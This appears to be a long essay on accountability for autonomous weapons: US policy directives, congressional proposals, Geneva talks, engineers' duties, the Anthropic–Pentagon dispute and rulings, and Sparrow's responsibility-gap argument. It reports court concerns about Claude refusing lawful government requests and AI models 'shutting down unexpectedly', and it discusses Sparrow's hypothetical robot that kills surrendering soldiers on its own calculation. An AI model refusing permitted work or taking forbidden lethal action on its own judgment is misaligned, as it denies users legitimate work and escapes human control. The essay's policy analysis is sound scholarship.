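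Militaries also choose targets with software that may never undergo a weapons review. Early in the war between the United States and Iran, a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blames outdated information in Maven, a system that evaluates possible targets. The school had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If Baker is right, the missile itself may have worked correctly. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and CSIS proposes closing this gap by treating the software that selects targets as part of the weapon.

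On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The directive's 2023 version was its first major update since 2012, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The memorandum demands that AI systems be reliable and controllable and operate lawfully, but it also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its effect will depend partly on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

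The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have approved a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a chance every year to weaken the rules without a vote in Congress.

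### Ten days for a legal review

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons. Lawyers must generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the department's announcement, reproduced by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

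Ten days is probably enough for lawyers to review a net launcher or a jammer that resembles one they already know. It is also enough for more complicated weapons if somebody has tested them properly first. But suppose a gun's software has to tell an attacking drone from a small civilian aircraft, and the tests included only four such aircraft. The lawyers would need to ask for more trials, which might take months. They could keep the ten days from starting by saying they don't yet have the necessary information, but that would delay a project the secretary of defence had told everyone to hurry.

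The memorandum makes refusing a request harder than approving one. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. Under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The announcement describes no duty to explain an approval. Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of using the weapon alongside the risk of delay, but officials will probably refuse less often if they have to write a report only when they refuse.

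These weapons are mostly defensive and aimed at machines, so they endanger civilians less than a munition that seeks out lorries. For the same reason, many are exempt from the senior review, which leaves the legal and safety reviews as the main checks. The memorandum does not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, but hurried reviewers could still miss that a gun's stray rounds would land in a village.

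### What Congress can demand

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that the Pentagon can change on its own. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that the directive had become the de facto national policy because no statute governed these weapons. Congress could pass one, which the Pentagon couldn't change by itself.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision to the Senate's defence bill for 2027 that would require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency.

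The committee's text also draws heavily on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would make the directive's review process law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that human operators be able to supervise the weapons and intervene or stop an attack, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not a step towards a ban.

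The requirement to allow supervision could matter most, depending on how officials read it. A strict reading would rule out a munition that flies beyond radio contact and picks its own target, because nobody could supervise or stop it. Under a loose reading, the munition would be allowed if an operator could supervise it until it lost its link. Congress should settle this in the wording, because commanders facing an enemy with jammers will otherwise prefer the loose reading.

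The existing directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so Kelly's provision wouldn't either, since it would only make the directive law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer are therefore too optimistic when they think the provision would effectively override the president's memorandum by keeping humans involved. The register and the targeting records would add more, because after a bad strike an investigator could find out what the software had identified the target as.

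The provision had apparently not become law by early December 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Stand-alone bills, such as the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, are usually less likely to become law than provisions in the defence bill, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year and lets most other bills lapse.

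Members can also ask questions. A week after the president's memorandum, Gallego (2026), another Arizona senator, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries might trick American weapons into killing civilians so that allies would close their bases to US forces. These are good questions, and two weeks was a reasonable time to answer them, but a single senator can't compel a reply.

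A committee has more power, because it can hold hearings and withhold money. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might require reports at intermediate stages of the legal review. Congress could enforce this by refusing to fund the fielding of an autonomous weapon until the armed services committees had received its legal review and test results, in secret if necessary. Members could notice that nobody had tested how the weapon responds to surrender, even if they didn't understand the software.

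This works only if a majority wants to use the power. The administration can also do a lot without new laws. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a November 2026 memorandum on the planned command states that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass legislation. And a law can give an office duties it has no money to perform. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check autonomous weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

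### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Congress can bind only the United States. In November 2026 the CCW's member states met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict them. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party could have blocked it.

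In earlier rounds, Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, and the United States preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty. Harvard's clinic observes that the countries that have resisted a treaty are investing heavily in these weapons. That investment gives them a motive to resist, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. Countries with no prospect of building such weapons also have an interest, since they give up little by banning them.

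A voluntary declaration would satisfy the conference's two-year mandate, because the experts need only recommend whether the instrument should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. She is right that the path is open, but the three opponents could block a binding instrument again in 2028.

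Supporters could instead negotiate without them. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Such a treaty binds only its members, though it can make the weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. Members may also leave if they face a serious threat. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

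Other states also have influence that doesn't depend on a treaty. American forces need foreign bases and permission to fly over foreign territory, which is why Gallego worries about losing them. A government could refuse permission unless it sees the test results for any autonomous weapon that American forces keep on its soil. If it has joined Additional Protocol I, it could also keep its troops out of operations that use weapons its own lawyers haven't been able to review. Few governments that depend on American protection would risk this over a weapon that had not yet hurt anyone, but they might after one bad accident.

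### The public

Citizens have a reason to make their own demands, because an army uses force in their name and with their money. The president's memorandum similarly traces the public's trust in the armed forces to an unbroken chain of accountability that begins with the democratic process. If a government fields a robot that shoots people who surrender, its voters have some responsibility if they knowingly allow this to continue, though they are not guilty in the way the officials are.

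Voters can't object to what they don't know about, and they know very little about these weapons. The Pentagon won't confirm which weapons it has reviewed, and its targeting doctrine is not public. Some secrecy is justified, but the Pentagon could publish how many autonomous weapons it reviewed each year, how many it rejected and how many it allowed by waiver. Voters would learn something important if the figures showed twelve reviews, no rejections and nine waivers, and publishing them wouldn't help an enemy defeat any of the weapons.

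Voters can reasonably insist that somebody independent inspect weapons, even though they don't understand recognition software and rarely choose a government because of its weapons policy. They expect the same for aircraft engines, which they don't understand either.

The civilians in most danger usually live in another country and can't vote in the one that sends the robots. Voters who are safe at home may also care more about their own soldiers, whom robots protect. So elections probably won't make governments care enough about foreign civilians, which is a good reason for legal rules that don't depend on public sympathy.

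### What officials say in reply

Officials object that adversaries will not wait. When Hegseth announced the new command, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). According to the president's memorandum, competitors already use such technology with little regard for human oversight.

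Delays in approving defensive weapons do get people killed. Suppose a base expects two dangerous drones a month, and a new gun would stop half of them. If officials take three months longer to approve the gun, about three drones that it would have stopped will get through. A government that ignores this is disregarding its own soldiers' lives.

But the argument supports fast reviews, and governments can speed them up by hiring more reviewers. The Pentagon has instead cut the staff of its main independent test office. An enemy's conduct also doesn't release an army from its duties to civilians, who have done nothing to lose their protection when their government uses unlawful weapons. And the military disadvantage of restraint depends on what a rule forbids. A rule against autonomous attacks on people in towns would still let an army defend its bases against drones and hunt tanks.

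Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, and officials also argue that it is enough. But it doesn't specify what evidence a state needs before deciding that a weapon can comply. Article 36 doesn't bind several of the most important military powers, and a state it does bind can decide in private that a weapon complies. A new agreement could require trials that include surrenders, or a new review whenever the software has changed by more than an agreed amount.

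States that break the present rules might also break precise ones, but precise rules are harder to evade unnoticed. If a treaty limited munitions to ten minutes of searching, recovering an intact one that had flown for an hour would be strong evidence of a violation.

Rules written now might also bar better weapons later. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that research could eventually produce autonomous weapons that comply with the law better than current systems. Treaties are slow to change, so a ban might outlast the reasons for it. States can reduce this risk by drafting narrowly. Their 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

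Governments could also give a rule an end date. For example, a treaty might forbid autonomous attacks on people for ten years, after which the ban would lapse unless the treaty's members renewed it. Anyone who thought a robot could learn to recognize surrender would have ten years to show it in trials, and in the meantime soldiers trying to surrender would not have to depend on an unproven system.

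## What engineers and companies owe, and who can hold them to it

An engineer who writes software for an autonomous weapon never orders an attack, and she may never find out where the army used her work. But a mistake in her recognition software goes into every copy of the weapon, while a commander's mistake usually affects one operation. She also knows things the commander can't easily learn in the field, such as which objects the software confuses. Her duties therefore mostly concern the uses she can foresee. If the army fires a munition designed for the desert into a town, the commander is to blame, but the engineer shares the blame if she knew the army planned to use it in towns and let her company advertise it as suitable.

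### Building safe systems

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued that robot killing may be disrespectful, divides designers' duties into two groups: building safe systems and designing for the law of armed conflict. On safety, he asks that an unmanned system be at least as safe as a crewed one that does the same job equally well. It must not endanger its operators or nearby aircraft, and it must reliably tell friend from enemy. Robots often do better in this comparison, and Sparrow thinks armies are morally required to use them for bomb disposal wherever they can, because otherwise a person must take the risk.

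Robots can also endanger soldiers. If a mine-clearing robot misses a mine, soldiers will walk across the field believing it is safe. A commander may send troops to recover a robot because it is expensive (a Predator cost more than $4.5 million) or contains secrets. A government may also start a war expecting robots to finish it, then have to send people. A designer can make a robot cheap enough to abandon, but a cheap robot is more likely to miss a mine. Commanders may also trust a better robot more and give it harder missions. Sparrow wants designers to think through these trade-offs before they build.

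Some safety measures create new dangers. For example, an engineer might fit a small explosive charge that destroys the robot's computer when someone opens the case. Soldiers would no longer need to recover a wrecked robot, but the charge could maim a child who found it. Software that erases the computer's memory would protect most of the robot's secrets without that risk.

Sparrow also includes the operators' mental health under safety. A drone crew in Nevada may watch a massacre on a screen and then drive home to their families. More realistic displays may make this worse, and a crew with more power to intervene will have more to regret. He thinks the worst design leaves operators believing they could have prevented something when they couldn't. If a missile needs 40 seconds to arrive and a gunman is 10 seconds from a house, the screen should make clear that the missile would be too late.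 Sparrow admits that his remarks on stress are partly speculative, because little of the research is public.

### Designing for the law of armed conflict

Sparrow doubts that machines will reliably apply distinction and proportionality in the foreseeable future, so he wants a person to decide before a robot uses lethal force. The operator's display then matters a great deal. If the software draws a red box round a man and labels him "hostile", a tired operator will probably agree. Sparrow cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that automation can become a "moral buffer" that lets operators tell themselves the machine made the decision.

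A better screen would show the unmarked video, the software's detections and their confidence levels, the age of any intelligence reports, and the other people within range of the blast. After the strike, the camera should stay on the target long enough for the operator to see the result. This conflicts with the aim of reducing his stress. The law should take priority, because an army can give operators rest and treatment but can't undo an unlawful attack.

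Designers also affect how long the operator has to decide. Suppose he supervises six drones, and each proposes a target every two minutes. He gets a proposal every 20 seconds on average. If he needs 30 seconds to check one properly, he will fall behind or stop checking. With three drones he would have 40 seconds. However many drones he supervises, a drone should not fire if he hasn't answered in time. Sparrow points out that operators who are in no danger themselves can usually be cautious, unless the drone is protecting nearby troops.

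The drone should normally also hold its fire when its radio link fails, but it still has to go somewhere. It may cross the path of airliners if it flies home, fall into enemy hands if it lands, or hit a house if it crashes. Engineers should let the crew choose among these options for each mission and show them the choice before launch. The drone should record what it detected and did while the link was down. Sparrow wants such records so that investigators can trace who was responsible for a mistake.

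Sparrow would also give operators alternatives to shooting. If a man walks towards a checkpoint, an operator whose robot has only a gun can shoot or do nothing. With a loudspeaker, the operator could tell the man to stop. Sparrow is uneasy about controls modelled on the PlayStation, because operators may feel that they are playing a game. But familiar controls are easy to learn, so designers could keep them for steering and require a separate, deliberate action to fire.

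### Reliable machines, not artificial consciences

Lucas asks engineers to build safe, reliable and lawful machines, not artificial consciences. He argues that machines can't commit war crimes because they have no beliefs or intentions, so the law must hold people accountable for reckless or negligent work on them.

Lucas judges the makers of a faulty weapon by how careful they were. If they tested it rigorously and in good faith, he considers their work lawful and morally justified even if the weapon later fails, though he thinks the victims should still receive compensation. If they skipped or falsified the tests, or remained culpably ignorant, he wants courts to treat this as criminal negligence, reckless endangerment or even a war crime.

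Suppose two companies' drones each mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. One company had included buses in thousands of trials and found no problem. The other left buses out because its managers suspected the drones would misidentify them. The results are equally terrible, but only the second company was reckless. Lucas's distinction seems right, although the first company must still correct the fault once it knows about it.

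His proposal for training is less convincing. Everyone who works on these weapons would have to attend a seminar of at least eight hours on his precepts and sign a copy of them. Anyone who didn't would be liable for accidents under his precept on criminal negligence. That could punish a careful engineer for missing a class, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone tested the weapons. His proposal for contracts is better. Officials would write his benchmarks of human performance into them so that engineers know the required standard before they start.

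Lucas's standard also misses some of Sparrow's concerns. A drone could meet every benchmark on a test range and still have a screen that leads tired crews to approve bad targets. Engineers have to test the machine and its crew together to catch this.

### What the professional codes require

The main American codes of ethics for engineers and computing professionals are written for the field in general and don't mention the law of armed conflict. These include the codes of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the IEEE, which is a society for electrical and computer engineers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), as well as a code for software engineers shared by the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society.

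| Code | General duty | Duty when there is a danger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount" | If overruled on a danger to life, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | The society can discipline members, and state boards can revoke licences under similar rules |
| IEEE | Hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount" | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | Censure, suspension or expulsion |
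| ACM | Contribute to human well-being and avoid harm | Report signs of risk, and consider whistleblowing if leaders don't act | Suspension or expulsion |
| Joint software code | Approve software only with good reason to believe it is safe | Disclose dangers to appropriate people or authorities | None of its own |

The NSPE and IEEE codes don't specify whether "the public" includes civilians in an enemy country. The term should include them, since they are the people a weapon is most likely to harm by mistake. The ACM's code is clearer, because it treats all people as stakeholders in computing.

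It is also the only one of the four that deals directly with intended harm, which makes it the most useful for weapons. When a system is intended to cause harm, the people responsible must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. That requirement would apply to a munition whose recognition software changes every few weeks.

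Professional codes carry weak sanctions. An engineer whom the ACM expels can keep writing weapons software, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise. Most American states don't require engineers at manufacturing companies to have a licence, and the national licensing exam for software engineers ended in 2019 because so few people took it. The codes still help an engineer who wants to refuse a task, because she can point to a published rule instead of a personal scruple.

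### Designing, reporting, refusing and leaving

Suppose an engineer works on a munition that searches for and attacks military lorries. After an update, she finds that the munition recognizes only 80% of ambulances, down from 98%, so it now misses ten times as many. The company has promised to deliver the update on Friday.

If the engineer can, she should build in a constraint, perhaps one that blocks an attack whenever the old version of the software recognizes an ambulance. Engineers always owe this kind of work when it is feasible and they control that part of the weapon. She must also tell the army about the constraint, because otherwise a commander may rely on an attack that the weapon will block.

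If she can't fix the defect by Friday, she must report it. She needs good evidence but not proof that someone will die, because the army can easily check her report and may otherwise never learn of the problem. She should start with her manager and, if he does nothing, go to the army's testers, then to an inspector general or Congress. A federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell such officials about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The law doesn't protect her if she gives classified test results to a newspaper.

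She must refuse if her manager tells her to leave the ambulances out of the test report, because that would deceive the people who decide whether to use the munition. She must also refuse to remove a constraint that the weapon needs to comply with the law of war in its intended role. But she doesn't have to refuse every time she disagrees. If officials have seen the 80% figure and restricted the munition to an area with no ambulances, she may keep working on it even if she would have preferred to wait.

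An engineer seldom has a duty to leave, but she must if her reports have changed nothing and any further work would help to field a weapon that she has good reason to think the army will use unlawfully. She may leave much earlier, since nobody is obliged to build weapons. Sparrow thinks it is an open question whether engineers should do military work at all while more urgent human needs go unmet.

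If an engineer leaves, someone less careful may replace her. That is a good reason to stay while her objections get results, but not if they have changed nothing in two years.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone video for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. The protests led Google to let the contract expire, but other companies continued the work. Kevin Baker blames outdated information in Maven for the later strike on the school in Minab.

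### The Anthropic dispute

A company can also refuse to allow some military uses of its product. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

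In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It objected on principle as well, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei said he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations, and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

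The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

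On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

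Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### The August ruling

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the dispute went to two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of those laws to be filed directly with an appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation in California, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

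On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them publicly, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law on supply-chain risk, which concerns the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at contract terms that a supplier openly insists on.

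The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin also thought the Pentagon's conduct undermined its claim of danger. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic and wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers.

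The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* reports that the government said it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation, but much less so if the limits are fixed in advance and the supplier can't change the model remotely.

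### The September ruling and what followed

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState.

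The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Katsas described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Henderson replied that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

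The two courts could reach different results partly because the laws differ, but they also disagreed about why officials had acted and how much danger Claude posed. The majority relied on instances in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In the instance Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

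The evidence before Lin suggests that a deliberate mid-operation shutdown by Anthropic is very unlikely. The Pentagon has more reason to worry about unplanned refusals. A model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse lawful ones that resemble them, and testers can't try every request in advance. But they can test each new version before the Pentagon uses it, and they already do.

The majority's reading could also affect constraints built into weapons. An ethical governor that the Pentagon orders is part of the product, but under that reading, one that a manufacturer adds unasked could count as manipulation, even if the manufacturer is completely open about it. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security before excluding the company. Even so, a cautious manufacturer might build only the constraints its customer orders.

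On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

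### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

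OpenAI also said it would keep its own "safety layer". Amodei, who runs a competing company, dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. A working safety layer might block a forbidden use automatically, whereas Anthropic's terms required it to trust the Pentagon to keep its promise. Outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI's layer works.

Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so a company that wanted new business had a strong reason not to raise such concerns. Some people who build the models disagreed with their employers' silence or the Pentagon's response. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

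### Whether makers may set limits beyond the law

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Roughly, Anthropic said its product was not ready for certain uses, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe. So they disagreed partly about who should judge whether a machine is reliable.

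A manufacturer is often in a good position to judge what its product can reliably do. A builder can't expect a manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes to approve a twelve-tonne lift, even if the lift is lawful. But a limit based on reliability should change with the evidence. If independent trials showed that Claude could safely control a ship's anti-missile gun, Anthropic would have to drop its objection to that use or admit that it had another reason.

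"All lawful uses" also excludes letting a model choose targets in a town if it can't tell farmers from fighters, because the law of war already forbids that. Anthropic's limit on weapons therefore matters mainly when officials overestimate the model, or when the company objects to something the law allows. Officials may well overestimate it, since the Pentagon keeps its weapons reviews secret and has cut the staff of its main independent test office.

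The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is strongest when the limits are based on values. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. An officer whose operation depends on software from ten companies might have to satisfy ten different sets of ethical limits, some of which could be foolish. A supplier might even refuse to let an army defend a country that its owner dislikes.

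But the government's authority over the army doesn't give it authority over what citizens must build. If it decides to field an autonomous weapon, it still has to find someone willing to make it. If the country really needs a supplier's help, Congress can pass a law requiring that help, so that elected representatives make the decision openly instead of one cabinet member making it in a contract negotiation.

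The best compromise is to let makers set limits beyond the law if they state them openly before the sale and define them clearly enough for commanders to plan around. The government can then buy from someone else. A fixed ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare meets this test, but a requirement to call the company during an operation does not. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, he was right to object. The compromise would be harder to accept if only one company could supply something essential, because that company could then decide for everyone by refusing. Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

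A government that punishes a company, rather than just declining to buy its product, may make engineers less willing to admit that a product isn't ready. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the penalties could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Keeping a supplier out of military systems is a fairly limited response to a disagreement over terms. Forbidding every military contractor to do any business with the supplier, as Hegseth tried to do, is much more likely to frighten other companies into silence.

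### Who can make demands on engineers

Purchasers have the most power, because they can refuse to pay. A defence ministry can write a contract that requires trials with surrendering soldiers, gives it the right to inspect the software, and lets it withhold the last payment until an independent team has tested the weapon. But as the Anthropic dispute shows, a purchaser can also use its power to remove limits. A manufacturer that sells only to one ministry will find that pressure very hard to resist.

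Employers can give someone the authority to stop a delivery, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on that delivery. Colleagues often notice a defect first, and many software teams already require a second engineer to approve each change. That engineer can demand to see the ambulance results before approving an update. This works only if managers don't find someone else to approve it.

Professional bodies have little power over engineers who don't need to be members, but they could make their codes more specific. For example, the ACM could forbid members to sign a weapon's test report that leaves out known failures to recognize surrender. An engineer could show her manager that rule, which would be harder to argue with than a general duty to avoid harm.

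Courts can enforce contracts and protect engineers who report defects, but they decide only the claims brought to them. Neither court in the Anthropic dispute had to decide whether an army may lawfully let a language model choose whom to kill. Lin ruled on speech, fair procedure and a procurement law, none of which required her to find out how often Claude would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

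## Who answers when a constrained robot kills unlawfully

If a weapon killed civilians and prosecutors charged someone over it, a court might have to find out how often the software makes that mistake. The duties of officials, commanders and engineers mostly apply before anyone gets hurt, while liability comes afterwards and doesn't always match those duties. An official who skips a test has failed in his duty even if the weapon never hits the wrong target. A weapon may also kill a nurse even though everyone did what they should.

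Liability can also mean several things: having to explain what happened, accept blame, go to prison or pay compensation. The same party need not do all of these. A state, for example, can pay compensation but can't go to prison. Opponents of autonomous weapons are usually concerned with blame and punishment when they warn of a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) describes this gap as an "accountability vacuum" that results from a lack of meaningful human control.

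### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, when writing about machines that learn. Once a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its operator can no longer predict what it will do, and Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they couldn't sufficiently control. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) developed a similar worry into an argument against using autonomous weapons in war.

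He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly face one for the robot's attack:

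1. An army may fight only in ways that allow someone to be justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a robot really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible for its choices.
3. It is equally unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the robot responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no one else.
6. So an army may not use such a robot.

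Sparrow's reasons for the first premise go beyond punishment. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for their deaths treats them like vermin. He also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that rules such as distinction work only if they apply to identifiable people.

Sparrow applies the argument only to a robot that acts on aims and beliefs it can revise, but lacks the moral understanding that would make it responsible. He compares it to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but doesn't fully understand what is wrong with them. An unpredictable weapon is not enough to create a gap. He compares the weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, which sometimes hits the wrong place, and holds the officer who orders the fire responsible for the deaths. A munition that misidentifies an ambulance as a lorry falls far short of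 the robot he describes, so his argument doesn't cover most of the weapons that armies might field soon. Matthias's version covers more of them, because it requires only a machine whose learning has made it hard to predict.

### Replies about the programmers and the commander

Sparrow gives two reasons to excuse the programmers. If they warned the army that the robot might attack the wrong targets, the army took over the responsibility by using it anyway. And a robot that learns may do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He makes an exception for negligence, but that exception may cover more than he suggests. Unlike parents, who can't stop their children growing up, a company can decide whether its weapon keeps learning after delivery. If it lets the learning continue, it is partly responsible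 for the unpredictability.

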